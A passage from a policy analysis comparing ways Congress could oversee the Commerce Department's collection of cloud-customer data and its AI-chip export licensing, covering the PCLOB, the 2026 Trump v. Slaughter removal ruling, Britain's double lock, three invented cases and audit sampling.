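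### Should Congress extend the board or copy it?

The board's main advantage is that it already exists. Its staff includes lawyers, policy analysts and technologists, many with national security backgrounds, who know how to work with classified files and negotiate over what to publish. A new agency would need time to hire such people and get them security clearances. The board also has a legal right to information from several departments, and Congress needed two attempts to write that right into a workable law.

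The board has little experience with trade controls. The law requires the President to choose members for their expertise in civil liberties and privacy, and someone with that background may not know why a chip's memory bandwidth matters or how a shell company in Malaysia hides its owner. The board could hire consultants or borrow federal employees, but the most obvious employees to borrow are at the Commerce Department, and they might have to review their colleagues' decisions.

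This weakness is manageable for customer reporting, because a reviewer can check how officials used a list without knowing much about chips. Licensing would require much more technical knowledge, and the board could only advise after four departments had argued over the decision.

The extra work could also distract the board from overseeing surveillance. Even in good years it has had no more than a few dozen staff, and it oversees programs with hundreds of thousands of targets. A small team could review a sample of files from the Bureau of Industry and Security, but Congress would need to pay for it separately. Otherwise a dispute over one large chip sale might take up the time of staff who are supposed to oversee the FBI.

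Several proposals would expand the board's role or create a similar body, though none was designed for export controls. The closest was a 2011 cybersecurity bill, which died in Congress. It would have encouraged companies to share information about hacking threats with the government and had the board report each year on the effects on privacy. The bill resembles the cloud proposals because the information companies passed on could have concerned their customers.

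Wyden and Tulsi Gabbard, then a Democratic member of the House, led a broader attempt in 2015. Their Strengthening Privacy, Oversight, and Transparency Act would have let the board look beyond terrorism to other foreign-intelligence work, issue its own subpoenas and employ all its members full time. It didn't pass, but it would be a good starting point for some of the amendments needed to let the board review the Bureau.

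In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise it, recommended strengthening the board so that it could oversee agencies' use of AI in counterterrorism. That would have given the board more resources for this work but kept the limit that excludes most chip rules.

In April 2024, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center and Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union went further, proposing the board as a model for independent oversight of the AI systems that security agencies use. Their article, *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, appeared in the online journal Just Security.

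These two proposals are about the government's own AI, such as software that helps decide which travelers to question, while the Bureau's files are about other people's AI and the chips it runs on. The same staff might be useful for both, since a technologist who can assess an agency's software could also judge whether the Bureau needs a company's training dates. But different parties are at risk, because a traveler whom the software wrongly flags may be an American with constitutional rights, while the customer on a chip exporter's list is usually a foreign company with almost none.

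Creating a separate board modeled on this one would avoid diluting its work on surveillance, and Congress could choose members who understood trade. But a new board with the same rules on appointments and quorum could stop working just as quickly. Congress could reduce that danger by requiring GAO to take over the reviews whenever either board went 90 days without a quorum. The President would then gain less by leaving seats empty.

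## Could Congress create a new body that is independent?

Congress can easily make a new body independent of the Bureau, but making it independent of the President became much harder in June 2026. If the body belongs to the executive branch and can block the Bureau's demands, the President can probably dismiss its members at will. Judges with life tenure could hold that power without the risk of being dismissed by the President. Members of a body that only investigates and reports might have some protection from dismissal, particularly if the body works for Congress.

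### What the Supreme Court decided

The new limit comes from the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). In March 2025 President Trump fired the last two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law. Congress had given the commissioners for-cause removal protection, meaning the President could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump claimed none of these grounds. He told the two Democrats their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

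In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Court upheld the law that limits the President's power to fire FTC commissioners. It reasoned that the FTC helped Congress and the courts and used none of the President's power. On 29 June 2026, in *Slaughter*, a case about the same law, the Court overruled that decision by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to one President, so officials who use it are using the President's power and the President must be able to fire them. Otherwise, he reasoned, voters would not know whom to blame when an agency did badly.

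The Court did not fully define executive power, but under its test an agency exercises that power when it "executes" a congressional mandate "against private parties". The FTC clearly does so, because it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them for penalties.

An overseer is a harder case because it would act on the Bureau rather than directly on a chipmaker. But if the Bureau needed the overseer's consent before requiring a cloud company to name its customers, the overseer would be helping to decide how the government enforces the law against that company. The Court also said that the President must be able to remove anyone within the President's "general administrative control". It would be hard to argue that a board with a veto over part of the Commerce Department falls outside that control.

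The Court left some questions open in a part of the opinion that Justice Clarence Thomas did not join. It did not decide whether Congress can protect the fixed-term judges of specialized courts such as the Tax Court. It also noted that some offices carry no executive power, and contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that help Congress legislate.

The ruling's effect on junior officials is also unclear. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court did not explicitly address "inferior officers", who have limited authority and work under a superior. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* reports that a federal appeals court was due in the autumn to consider the firing of two immigration judges.

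### Why the Federal Reserve is different

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted five to four to let Lisa Cook stay on the board of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, while she fought her dismissal. Trump had tried to fire her in August 2025 over alleged mortgage fraud, which the courts have yet to examine. The majority held that he should first have explained the evidence and given her a chance to answer it.

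The majority also held that Congress may protect the Federal Reserve's governors from dismissal without cause, because it saw the Federal Reserve as continuing a founding-era tradition of keeping monetary policy away from politicians. The First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816, helped manage the currency and were largely free of presidential control. The President appointed only five of the Second Bank's 25 directors, and private stockholders chose the rest.

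Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *Slaughter*, saw "serious tension" between the two decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls the Federal Reserve the only exception so far and suggests that the Court may look for similar founding-era examples in future cases.

The early history of trade restrictions favors presidential control, so it would be hard to find a historical precedent for an independent overseer of export controls. In 1794 Congress let President Washington impose a trade embargo while Congress was out of session, and the customs officers who enforced Jefferson's embargo of 1807 answered to the President.

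### The dissent

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, argued in *Slaughter* that the Constitution does not specifically address removal and leaves the choice to Congress and the President. Congress had been creating commissions with protected members since 1887, and more than a dozen presidents had accepted this. She also complained that the majority had not explained why the Federal Reserve or the Tax Court should be exempt, or what would happen to civil servants, many of whom exercise some executive power.

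Another of her objections is important for anyone designing an overseer. Many commissions must include members of both parties, who serve long, fixed terms. These rules can stay in the law but have little effect if the President can fire members at will. A President with that power can remove everyone from the other party and end any term early, as Trump did at the FTC.

The majority replied that agencies independent of the President are still subject to politics and often become more subservient to Congress. That is a serious objection to a commission that regulates much of the economy, but a weaker one to an overseer whose job is partly to tell Congress what the Bureau does in secret.

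### Four designs

| | Board with a veto | Board that reports | Panel of judges | Body inside Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members | The President, with Senate consent | The President, with Senate consent | The Chief Justice, from judges already in office | Congressional leaders of both parties |
| What it sees | Proposed demands and the reasons for them | Customer files at every agency that holds them | What the Bureau submits, plus required reports of violations | Files that the law opens to it |
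| What it can order | The Bureau to drop or narrow a demand | Nothing | The Bureau to stop or limit a collection program | Nothing |
| Can the President dismiss members? | Probably, at will | Arguably only for cause | No | Probably not |
| What Congress could add | A two-party quorum and a four-vote rule | Fixed reporting dates and guaranteed funding | Technical advisers and a lawyer for customers | Long terms and guaranteed funding |

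A board with a veto would change the Bureau's behavior most directly. The Bureau would need the approval of a five-member board, with no more than three members from one party, for any rule or order that made companies report on their customers. But if the Bureau sought approval to demand the name of every foreign customer of a Singapore cloud company and three members voted no, the President could fire all three and nominate people who would vote yes.

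A board that only reports would read the customer files, question officials and publish its findings, but it would have no vote on the Bureau's decisions. Its members could argue that they only inform Congress, and the Court treated informing Congress as different from enforcing the law. Shortly before *Slaughter*, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington had suggested that protection from removal might survive for "agencies with purely advisory functions", according to the National Law Review.

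The argument could still fail, because elsewhere in the *Slaughter* opinion the majority described investigative powers as "quintessentially executive". The appeal over the dismissed PCLOB members may give an early answer. In *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, James (2026) urges the court to side with the members.

Congress could improve the board's chances of being independent by stating in the law the grounds for dismissing its members, which it did not do for the PCLOB. It could also have the board report only to Congress. The Court said Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work but may not "foist" them on the President, and a board that also advises the President could more easily be classified as part of the executive branch. The board should probably not have the power to subpoena companies, because a subpoena uses government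 power against a private party. A congressional committee could issue subpoenas on the board's behalf.

A panel of judges sitting as a court would be the most secure, because federal judges hold office for life and Congress can remove them only by impeachment. Judges' seats on an executive board would not have the same protection. The *Slaughter* majority noted that the Chief Justice served on two early executive boards, and said the President could have removed him from them without affecting his position as a judge.

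Judges sitting as a court are also limited to deciding legal questions and can't give the government general advice. In 1792 Congress asked federal judges to assess disabled veterans' claims for pensions, subject to review by the Secretary of War. Several refused, because a decision that an executive official can overrule is not a court's decision. Congress would therefore have to give the panel a legal standard to apply and make its rulings final unless a higher court reversed them.

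The panel could ask whether the Bureau needed each piece of information for a purpose in the law and deleted it on time. It could not decide whether China should have H200 chips. The surveillance court's yearly approvals are one precedent for reviewing the rules without reading every name. Another is a 1967 case on housing inspections, in which the Supreme Court held that inspectors need a warrant if a resident refuses entry, but let judges approve inspections of a whole area under reasonable standards, without suspicion about any one home.

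A body inside Congress would do much the same work as the reporting board without depending on the President's choice of members. In *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), the law firm Gibson Dunn reads *Slaughter* as leaving open protection from removal for agencies in the legislative branch. Such a body could not veto anything, because an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the law. The Court applied that rule in 1986 when it stopped the head of GAO from deciding federal budget cuts.

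Congress should make the new body's appointments itself. The President appoints the Librarian of Congress, and Trump fired her in May 2025. He also tried to remove Shira Perlmutter, who runs the Copyright Office within the library. The Supreme Court let Perlmutter stay while her lawsuit continued, without deciding who was right. A President would have fewer arguments for removing officials from an overseer that had no presidential appointees and did not perform functions like copyright registration.

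The new body would still need protection from Congress. A new majority might want to fire a director who had embarrassed its party's President. Congress could give the director a ten-year term and require a two-thirds vote of both chambers to end it early. That would help, though a later Congress could repeal the requirement.

### Substitutes for job security

The Congressional Research Service lists several ways to restrain a President who can fire an agency's members. Congress can require a quorum before the agency acts, or more than a simple majority to approve a decision. These requirements slow the agency down and sometimes prevent it from acting at all.

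In The Bulwark's *The Supreme Court Broke Independent Agencies*, administrative law scholar Todd Phillips proposes requiring members of both parties for a quorum. The President could still fire the members from the other party, but the agency could not act until the Senate confirmed replacements. Phillips thinks this would survive *Slaughter* because it doesn't protect anyone from being fired. In a brief supporting Slaughter, Bednar and Phillips (2025) had already pointed to the long history of quorum rules.

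If the board has a veto, the effect of losing a quorum depends on whether the Bureau can act while the board lacks one. If it can, a President who dislikes the board has a reason to fire its members. Many existing quorum rules have had this weakness. In Notice & Comment's *Slaughter Marked the End of Administrative Agencies’ Independence*, lawyer Harvey Reiter notes that Trump repeatedly fired enough members to deprive agencies of a quorum, even before *Slaughter*. If the Bureau has to wait, firing members also blocks the Bureau's new demands, so the President has a reason to keep the board working.

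Making the Bureau wait would be risky if the Senate were slow and smugglers were active. Congress could let programs the board had already approved continue for six months and block only new ones.

A four-vote rule on a five-member board would work similarly. With three members from the President's party and two from the other, any approval would need at least one minority vote. If the President fired both minority members, the remaining three could not approve anything. But the President might replace them with loyal supporters nominally from the other party, so the Senate would have to look closely at the nominees.

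Senate confirmation helps only if the President can't avoid it. Congress should bar temporary appointments to the board, so that a seat stays empty until the Senate confirms someone to fill it. A fixed term alone may discourage a President from removing a member but does not prevent it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fixed Term and “For Cause” Removal Provisions* (2026).

Reporting duties are more useful for a body whose main power is publication. The law could require the body to publish a report every March with the figures on customer data that the Bureau's annual reports leave out, and could bar the White House from editing it first. The National Taxpayer Advocate, who represents taxpayers inside the tax agency, already sends annual reports to Congress without review by the agency, the Treasury or the White House budget office.

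Guaranteed funding would stop Congress or the President from closing the body by cutting its budget. In 2024, the Supreme Court upheld a standing source of money for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. But this funding doesn't help if an agency's head refuses it, as the Bureau's acting director did in February 2025 by declining its next payment from the Federal Reserve. The law should therefore make payments to the new body automatic.

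The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that lawmakers can no longer count on minority commissioners to keep an agency's policies stable and should write its duties and limits into law in detail. That is good advice here. For example, if ECRA itself required the Bureau to delete customer lists after three years, the rule would remain even if the President fired every board member.

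Congress might want to try for-cause protection anyway, but it could do harm if courts strike it down. Notice & Comment describes two rulings by federal judges in Texas about the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and workers. In May 2026, one judge found he could not strike out the officials' protections and leave the rest of the law in place. In July, another found he could, partly because the law said its other provisions should survive. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that the Supreme Court did not settle this question for the FTC. If the law creating the new overseer had no such clause, a company could try to cancel the overseer's approvals by challenging its members' job protections.

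### Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister who wants to intercept someone's messages signs a warrant, and a Judicial Commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must normally approve it before it takes effect. This is known as the double lock. The judge reviews whether the surveillance is necessary and proportionate, using the principles that courts apply when someone challenges a government decision.

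A judge who refuses to approve a warrant must give written reasons. The minister can then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the group, to decide. In an emergency, the minister can issue a warrant before a judge approves it, but a judge must review it within three working days. If the judge refuses, the warrant ends, and the judge can order the agency to destroy what it collected.

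The Prime Minister appoints the commissioners on the recommendation of senior judges and the justice minister. They serve renewable three-year terms. Removing one early takes a vote of both houses of Parliament, except in cases such as bankruptcy or a prison sentence.

The Commissioner's office also inspects how agencies use their powers, and it has a panel of technology advisers. It must tell people about a serious error that significantly harmed them if it decides that doing so is in the public interest. Congress could give the new body a similar duty to customers whose details the Bureau recorded wrongly.

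Two lesser-known parts of the system are closer to customer reporting. Officials working for the Commissioner, who are not judges, decide more than 200,000 requests a year, mostly from the police, for communications data such as who called whom and when. Since a 2024 amendment, a Judicial Commissioner has also been able to approve a category of datasets in which people have little expectation of privacy. Intelligence agencies can then use datasets in that category without returning to the judge for each one. Privacy groups objected that the change loosened the rules. For chip-customer lists, which are mostly about companies, approval by category seems a sensible way to keep a judge involved without creating a backlog.

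Critics of the double lock say that judges hear only the government's side and refuse very few warrants. A low refusal rate could also mean that officials prepare careful applications because they expect a judge to read them. The failures at MI5, the domestic security service, are stronger evidence against the system. In 2019 it emerged that MI5 had kept intercepted data without proper safeguards for years and had been slow to tell the Commissioner. Judges had been approving its warrants based on incomplete information. In 2023 a special tribunal found serious failings that went back to 2014. The Commissioner's inspectors investigated and imposed stricter checks once they knew, which is a good argument for letting one body both approve warrants and carry out inspections.

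The system can also do little to reassure the public. In February 2025, *The Washington Post* reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to give it access to encrypted cloud backups. The law requires a Judicial Commissioner to approve such orders and forbids companies from revealing them, so customers could not learn whether a judge had considered their interests.

Congress can copy only part of the double lock. A retired judge on a three-year term would be an ordinary official under American law, and after *Slaughter* the President could probably fire one who vetoed the Bureau's demands. To prevent that, Congress would need to use federal judges sitting as a court. Many older federal judges take reduced caseloads and keep their life tenure, so some might have time for the work.

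### The Data Protection Review Court

The United States already has a body that hears complaints from foreigners who can't prove that anyone collected their data. The Attorney General set it up by regulation under the 2022 executive order on signals intelligence.

A person in a qualifying country complains through a public authority there. An official in the US intelligence director's office investigates, and the person can then ask the Data Protection Review Court to review the result. Three judges read the classified file, and a lawyer with a security clearance, called a special advocate, presents the complainant's interests. If the judges find a violation, they can order an intelligence agency to fix it, for example by deleting the data.

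The Wuhan laboratory's biggest problem in an ordinary court is that it can't show that the Bureau has its name. It would not need to show this to complain to a similar body. But the complainant learns only that the review either found no violation or led to an appropriate remedy, not which. This secrecy protects intelligence sources. The Bureau would have less reason for it, since a company that corrects its own address in a customer file learns nothing about spying.

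Despite its name, the Data Protection Review Court is part of the Justice Department. The Attorney General appoints its judges for renewable four-year terms, cannot supervise their decisions, and can remove them only for reasons such as misconduct or neglect of duty. *Slaughter* might not threaten these limits directly, because the executive branch imposed them on itself. In the 1974 case over President Nixon's tapes, the Supreme Court held that an Attorney General's regulation protecting a special prosecutor was binding while it remained in force. But the limits protecting the review court's judges could still be removed, because an Attorney General can rewrite a regulation and a President can revoke an executive order.

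Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the European data-transfer agreement that the order underpins, arguing in part that the review court was not independent. The EU's General Court rejected the case in September 2025, finding the safeguards for the judges' independence sufficient and noting that the European Commission could suspend the agreement if American law changed. Latombe appealed the next month. The review court has little public record. When the Commission first reviewed the agreement in 2024, the complaints system had apparently not yet received a complaint from Europe.

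Congress could establish a similar court for the Bureau's customers by law, so that no President could abolish it alone. In The Regulatory Review's *Preserving the Adjudicative Capacity of Non-Article III Tribunals* (2026), Samuel Estreicher, a law professor who filed a brief on Slaughter's side, suggests that the legally safest design is to let such bodies give advice that has no force unless the parties accept it or a regular court enforces it after considering the case afresh. But attracting good people to such a body would be harder, and it might reassure the public less.

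Estreicher's other option is a body that only decides cases. It would write no rules and impose no penalties, and its orders would take effect only when a court enforced them. The President could appoint a majority of its members from the President's own party by the first midterm elections. Customer complaints would fit this model well, since most would concern facts such as who owns a company. The Court has not said whether Congress can protect the members of such a body from removal by the President, though it did not overrule a 1958 decision that protected officials who settled claims from the Second World War.

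### Cost, delay, leaks and capture

The simplest objection to a new body is cost. The PCLOB spent between $10 million and $15 million a year before the 2025 dismissals, equal to 5 to 8 percent of the Bureau's 2024 budget of about $191 million. Spending that much on a new body would be hard to justify if the money came out of pay for licensing officers, whom the Bureau is already short of. A small office could start with the customer lists and grow only if it found problems.

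Delay is a more serious worry. Licensing is already slow, and requiring a judge to approve each application would make it slower. Approving the Bureau's collection rules once a year would not delay individual licenses. In urgent cases, such as when investigators are chasing a shipment of chips, the Bureau could collect information that its rules did not cover and then ask for approval within three working days, as British ministers do.

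Each additional person who reads a secret file might leak it. Reviewers could reduce this risk by reading files on the Bureau's own computers, with every search recorded and names replaced by codes until needed. The Edwards leak came from a Treasury employee with ordinary access to bank reports, so the overseer's searches should face the same checks as everyone else's. Some added risk would remain, which is a reason to keep the staff small.

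The companies the Bureau regulates might also gain too much influence over the overseer. People who understand chip sales have often worked for a chipmaker or a cloud provider, and may hope to return. Large exporters can also afford lawyers to argue that a reporting duty is too broad, while most customers on the lists will never know the duty is under review. The overseer could end up reducing paperwork for companies such as Nvidia and justifying it as privacy protection.

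Congress could forbid members and senior staff to own shares in these companies, or to work for them in the two years before and after their service. It could also make the overseer publish a record of its meetings with industry. A more direct answer would be a lawyer who represented the customers, like the special advocates in the review court, and could point out when an exporter's interests differed from the customers'. The limits on shareholding and employment would shrink the pool of people who know the trade, so the overseer would probably have to train some of its own experts or borrow them from government laboratories.

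## How would each arrangement handle the same cases?

No single arrangement handles all three of the cases below well. An inspector general (IG) required to take complaints would do the most for a customer whom a company has wrongly reported. A panel of judges would be best at stopping an overly broad demand for data, and auditors and Congress would mostly be the ones to deal with a questionable license. The cases are invented, but they use the rules as they stood in early December 2026.

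The five arrangements are:

- today's rules, unchanged
- fuller court review, in which companies can bring ordinary Administrative Procedure Act (APA) suits against the Bureau
- a stronger IG at Commerce, with a yearly review of customer files and a duty to answer complaints, including complaints from foreigners
- an extended PCLOB, with enough members to act and a remit that covers customer reporting and foreign companies
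- a new panel of federal judges, which approves the Bureau's rules for collecting customer data each year and must approve any unusually broad demand in advance

A new body could take other forms, but a panel of judges could stop the Bureau, and the President could not dismiss the judges.

### Invented case one: a laboratory loses its chips

A university laboratory in Malaysia rents 64 H200 chips from a data center in Johor to study crop diseases. The data center's Chinese customers use chips totaling 11.5 million TPP, just under the remote access rule's threshold of 12 million. A clerk confuses the university with a Chinese-owned college of a similar name and counts the laboratory as a restricted customer. Its 64 chips, at 15,832 TPP each, add about 1 million TPP. It is unclear whether the Bureau adds up TPP across customers, but if it does, the data center now needs a license.

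The operator applies for one and names the laboratory in the application. A manager then notices that dropping the laboratory would bring the total back under the threshold. The manager cancels the laboratory's account and withdraws the application, but the Bureau still has the laboratory's name.

Host governments may also put pressure on operators, including through orders that no American overseer could reverse. In the November rule, BIS warned that it would consider import restrictions and tighter chip controls for countries that tolerate evasion. The day after BIS filed its listing of Megaspeed and six other entities, Malaysiakini's *Mida orders data centre operators to block seven US-blacklisted entities* (2026) reported that Malaysia's investment agency had told data centers to cut off seven blacklisted entities.

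Under today's rules, the laboratory learns at once that it has lost access, but the operator doesn't have to explain why. The laboratory can write to the Bureau, but it has no right to see or correct the application, which stays confidential. An auditor might not find the mistake until years later, if at all.

Fuller court review changes little. The operator canceled the account, so the laboratory has no government decision to challenge, and it may not know that the Bureau has its name. If Congress also required the Bureau to notify customers, the laboratory could at least ask for a correction and sue if the Bureau refused.

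The stronger IG is more useful here. The laboratory could complain without proving that a file existed. An auditor could find the entry, check who owns the university, and ask the Bureau to correct the entry, perhaps within weeks. The names of the operator's other customers would stay secret. The IG couldn't force the Bureau to agree or the operator to restore the account, but a letter confirming the correction would help the laboratory rent chips elsewhere.

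The extended PCLOB might notice in a yearly review that companies often confused similar names, and recommend better checks. It would publish the pattern without naming the customers. The board could not decide complaints, so the laboratory would benefit only if the Bureau took the advice.

The judges could require ownership checks when they approved the Bureau's rules, but they wouldn't normally see an individual laboratory's entry. Congress could let customers complain to the judges, as foreigners can complain to the Data Protection Review Court. The judges could then order the Bureau to correct the entry, though the laboratory might wait months for a ruling.

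### Invented case two: every customer in five countries

The Bureau suspects that Chinese companies are renting chips through front companies. It orders three American cloud providers to hand over a year of usage records for every customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The order covers 40,000 customers, of whom 300 rent more than 100 chips each. Officials cite the duty to produce export records on request, although it is doubtful that this duty covers all cloud usage.

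Today, the providers learn of the order when they receive it. They can refuse to comply, which forces the Bureau to ask a court to enforce the order, and they can cite the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what they may give the government. But a provider that needs licenses for its next shipment of chips has a reason to cooperate. The customers probably don't find out, and Congress finds out only if someone tells it or a committee asks. The records and the reasons for the order stay secret.

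Under fuller court review, a provider could also argue that the Bureau had no good reason to collect 39,700 small customers' records. A judge might suspend the order within weeks. The public would learn about the dispute, though the judge could keep sensitive evidence private. If all three providers complied without objecting, no court would review the order.

The IG might not see the order until the yearly review, by which time the Bureau could have held the records for 11 months. Auditors could then count how many of the 40,000 names had led to an investigation, report the result to Congress and recommend deleting the rest. Congress could shorten the wait by requiring the Bureau to send the IG all broad orders on the day it issues them.

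If the Bureau consulted the extended PCLOB first, the board could object before the providers handed over any records. It could also question the Treasury and the National Security Council if they had asked for the data. The Bureau could go ahead anyway, but the board's reports to Congress would have to list the rejected advice. Board members could publish their objections while keeping the customers' names and any classified evidence secret.

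The panel of judges has the clearest advantage in this case because it would review the order before the Bureau collected anything. It could limit the order to the 300 large customers and let officials return with evidence if they needed to cover more customers. Front companies might respond by splitting their rentals among many small accounts, so the judges would also need to hear why a narrower order might miss them.

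The surveillance court often makes changes of this kind. The Department of Justice (2026) reported to Congress that the court received 257 proposed applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches in 2025. The court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full, so it changed or refused 39 percent of them. These figures include changes the government made after the court raised concerns, which a count of final refusals would miss.

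The public would still learn very little about a particular order. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts must publish how many applications the surveillance court grants, modifies and denies each year, and the names of the court's outside advisers, according to the office's *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. Congress could require the same figures from the new panel. From those figures, the 40,000 customers would learn at most that the judges had modified one demand.

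### Invented case three: the boss overrules the staff

An exporter applies to sell 50,000 H200s to a cloud company in Shenzhen. The Bureau's licensing staff recommend denying the license because they believe one of the buyer's remote users supplies the Chinese navy. The under secretary approves it anyway. State, Defense and Energy don't object.

The under secretary has the authority to overrule the staff and may be right to do so if their evidence is weak. An overseer should check whether the under secretary gave a lawful reason in writing and whether the other departments knew about the staff's doubts.

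GAO found in 2025 that the Bureau keeps its background reports on foreign buyers on a classified website that only a limited number of Defense and Energy staff can open. Energy officials said they didn't always know that a report existed. Departments sometimes recommended refusing a license just to start the dispute process, where they would see more of the evidence.

Defense officials also said they were looking up old licenses as precedents when they discovered that the Bureau had removed agreed conditions from seven of them. The Bureau acknowledged removing conditions from five and argued that those conditions were unnecessary. Even if they were, the departments should not have had to discover the changes by chance.

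Under today's rules, the staff's objection in the invented case might stay inside the Bureau, though the staff could take it to the IG or to Congress. A committee's senior minority member can demand the file, but has to know to ask for it and by law can't publish it alone. Since 2025, Congress has required yearly reports on certain applications involving companies on the Entity List or a list of military users, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025). If the Shenzhen company were on neither list, those reports might not mention the sale.

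Even for listed companies, the public information is brief. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 states that the Bureau granted 16 new licenses for them between April and December 2025, "only for unusual situations" such as closing operations in sanctioned countries. It doesn't mention whether staff had objected to any of them.

Fuller court review would probably not help, because the exporter got what it wanted and would have no reason to sue. A competitor would have to show that the sale had harmed it, and wouldn't know about the staff's advice. The extended PCLOB could ask whether the customer list was accurate, but a dispute over military risk is outside its expertise. The panel of judges would have no role unless Congress let it review licenses.

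If a licensing officer complained, the stronger IG could learn of the case within days, compare the staff's memo with the approval, and report within months. The IG could not suspend the license or examine the White House's role in it. The public might learn that the under secretary had overruled staff without giving reasons, while the buyer's name and the intelligence about the navy supplier stayed secret.

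Congress could speed this up by requiring the Bureau to send the IG, GAO and the two main committees its written reasons whenever a political appointee overruled staff on a large chip license. If the exporter had to wait 30 days before shipping, the committees could at least object while the chips were still in the United States.

### Could judges approve every license?

BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in 2025, covering all kinds of goods. That is about 122 a day, assuming 250 working days. The surveillance court received 257 proposed applications, or about one a day.

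Federal judges also authorized 873 wiretaps in ordinary criminal cases in 2025, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. With the surveillance applications, the total is 1,130, so the Bureau had 27 times as many applications as judges had in both kinds of case combined.

Reviewing 30,500 license applications at one hour each would take about 15 judges, each working 2,000 hours a year. The government could find 15 judges, but an hour is too short to understand a complicated chip sale. At one working day per application, the government would need 122 judges. GAO counted only 218 funded positions in 2024 in the arm of the Bureau that handles licensing and writes rules.

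Court approval would also add to the delay. The surveillance court normally requires a proposed application at least seven days before the government wants a decision. Seven more days would lengthen BIS's 62-day average by 11 percent. BIS puts the 2024 average at 60 days, which suggests that most of the increase from 38 days in 2023 came before the Trump administration took office. According to Transport Topics, members of the chip industry's trade group waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licenses to sell to allies such as Canada and Japan.

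It would be feasible for the judges to review only the most sensitive chip licenses, since the Bureau expected its January 2026 rule to add about 100 applications a year, or about two a week. But the judges would still mostly repeat the four departments' work.

When there are tens of thousands of requests, the government often relies on audits instead of approving each one in advance. In 2025, the FBI made 29,203 requests for information through national security letters, which need no judge's approval, according to the Department of Justice. That is almost as many as the license applications the Bureau of Industry and Security handles.

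Broad demands for customer data are much rarer, and each can affect many more people. ODNI counted three orders on yearly Section 702 programs in 2025, for surveillance with about 350,000 targets. The government also applied three times for business records that year, and the court modified all three proposed orders. Under business-records orders, the government collected 268,369 unique identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers.

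If the Bureau made ten broad demands a year, a judge could spend a full week on each and use only 50 working days, a fifth of one judge's year. The law would need to define "broad" by the number of customers covered and count related orders together, so that the Bureau couldn't avoid review by splitting one demand into smaller ones.

### What a random sample can find

Auditors don't need to read every report to learn whether mistakes are common. Suppose that the Bureau receives 10,000 customer reports in a year and that 2 percent are improper, for instance because officials asked for information that the rules didn't allow. A report picked at random has a 98 percent chance of being proper. The chance that 150 such reports are all proper is 0.98 multiplied by itself 150 times, or about 4.8 percent. The chance of finding at least one improper report is therefore:

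1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 0.952, or about 95 percent.

On average, the auditors would find three in a sample of 150 reports. Reading all 150 at two working days each would take 300 days, a little more than one auditor's working year. The sample needed hardly grows with the total number of reports, so 150 would work almost as well for 100,000 as for 10,000.

If the auditors found nothing wrong, they could be fairly confident that fewer than 2 percent of the reports were improper. But well over 100 of the 10,000 could still be improper.

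The calculation also assumes that auditors recognize an improper report when they read it. If they recognized only half, the chance of finding at least one would fall to 1 − 0.99^150, or about 78 percent. An official who invents a plausible reason for a search may fool auditors, and a search that the system never recorded can't appear in the sample.

Sampling is worst at finding a single grave abuse. Suppose one official looks up a journalist's cloud account to identify a source, and the other 9,999 reports are in order. A sample of 150 reports has a 1.5 percent chance of including the one about the journalist. Auditors would have to read 9,500 reports to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

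Auditors could do better by also choosing files that look risky. They could read every broad demand, every search for a journalist or politician, and every search by someone without an assigned case. Intelligence oversight already combines full reviews with samples. When the NSA approves a search for an American in the messages it has collected under Section 702, the Justice Department reviews every approval afterwards, while ODNI reviews a sample. Complaints from customers and staff would also help, because they can point auditors to the file that matters.

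### How the arrangements compare

The ratings below assume that Congress has passed the changes each arrangement needs. A low rating for cost is an advantage.

| | Today's rules | Fuller court review | Stronger IG | Extended PCLOB | Panel of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Low: the Bureau decides most challenges to its own actions | High: judges have life tenure | Medium: reports to Congress, but the President can dismiss the IG | Low: the President has dismissed three members | High: the Chief Justice chooses from judges with life tenure |
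| Access | Medium: auditors may read the files but don't have to | Medium: a judge sees the file in a challenged case | High at Commerce, weaker at other departments | High: covers the whole executive branch | Medium: relies on what the Bureau submits |
| Speed | Low: recent audits took 16 months or more | Low: most suits take years, though urgent orders can take weeks | Medium: yearly reviews, with complaints in between | Low: past reports took from seven months to seven years | High for broad demands: rules before collection |
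| Power to stop | Low: needs the President, a new law or a narrow court case | High, if someone sues | None: can only recommend | None: can only advise | High for data demands, none for licenses |
| Protection of secrets | Medium: few people see the files, but the Bureau failed a hacking test | Medium: judges can read evidence in private, but lawsuits are public | High: auditors can work on the Bureau's own systems | High: staff are used to classified files | High: hearings are closed |
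| Cost | Low: no new staff | Medium: lawyers for both sides | Low: a few more auditors | Medium: more staff and members with trade expertise | Medium: existing judges, but new legal and technical staff |

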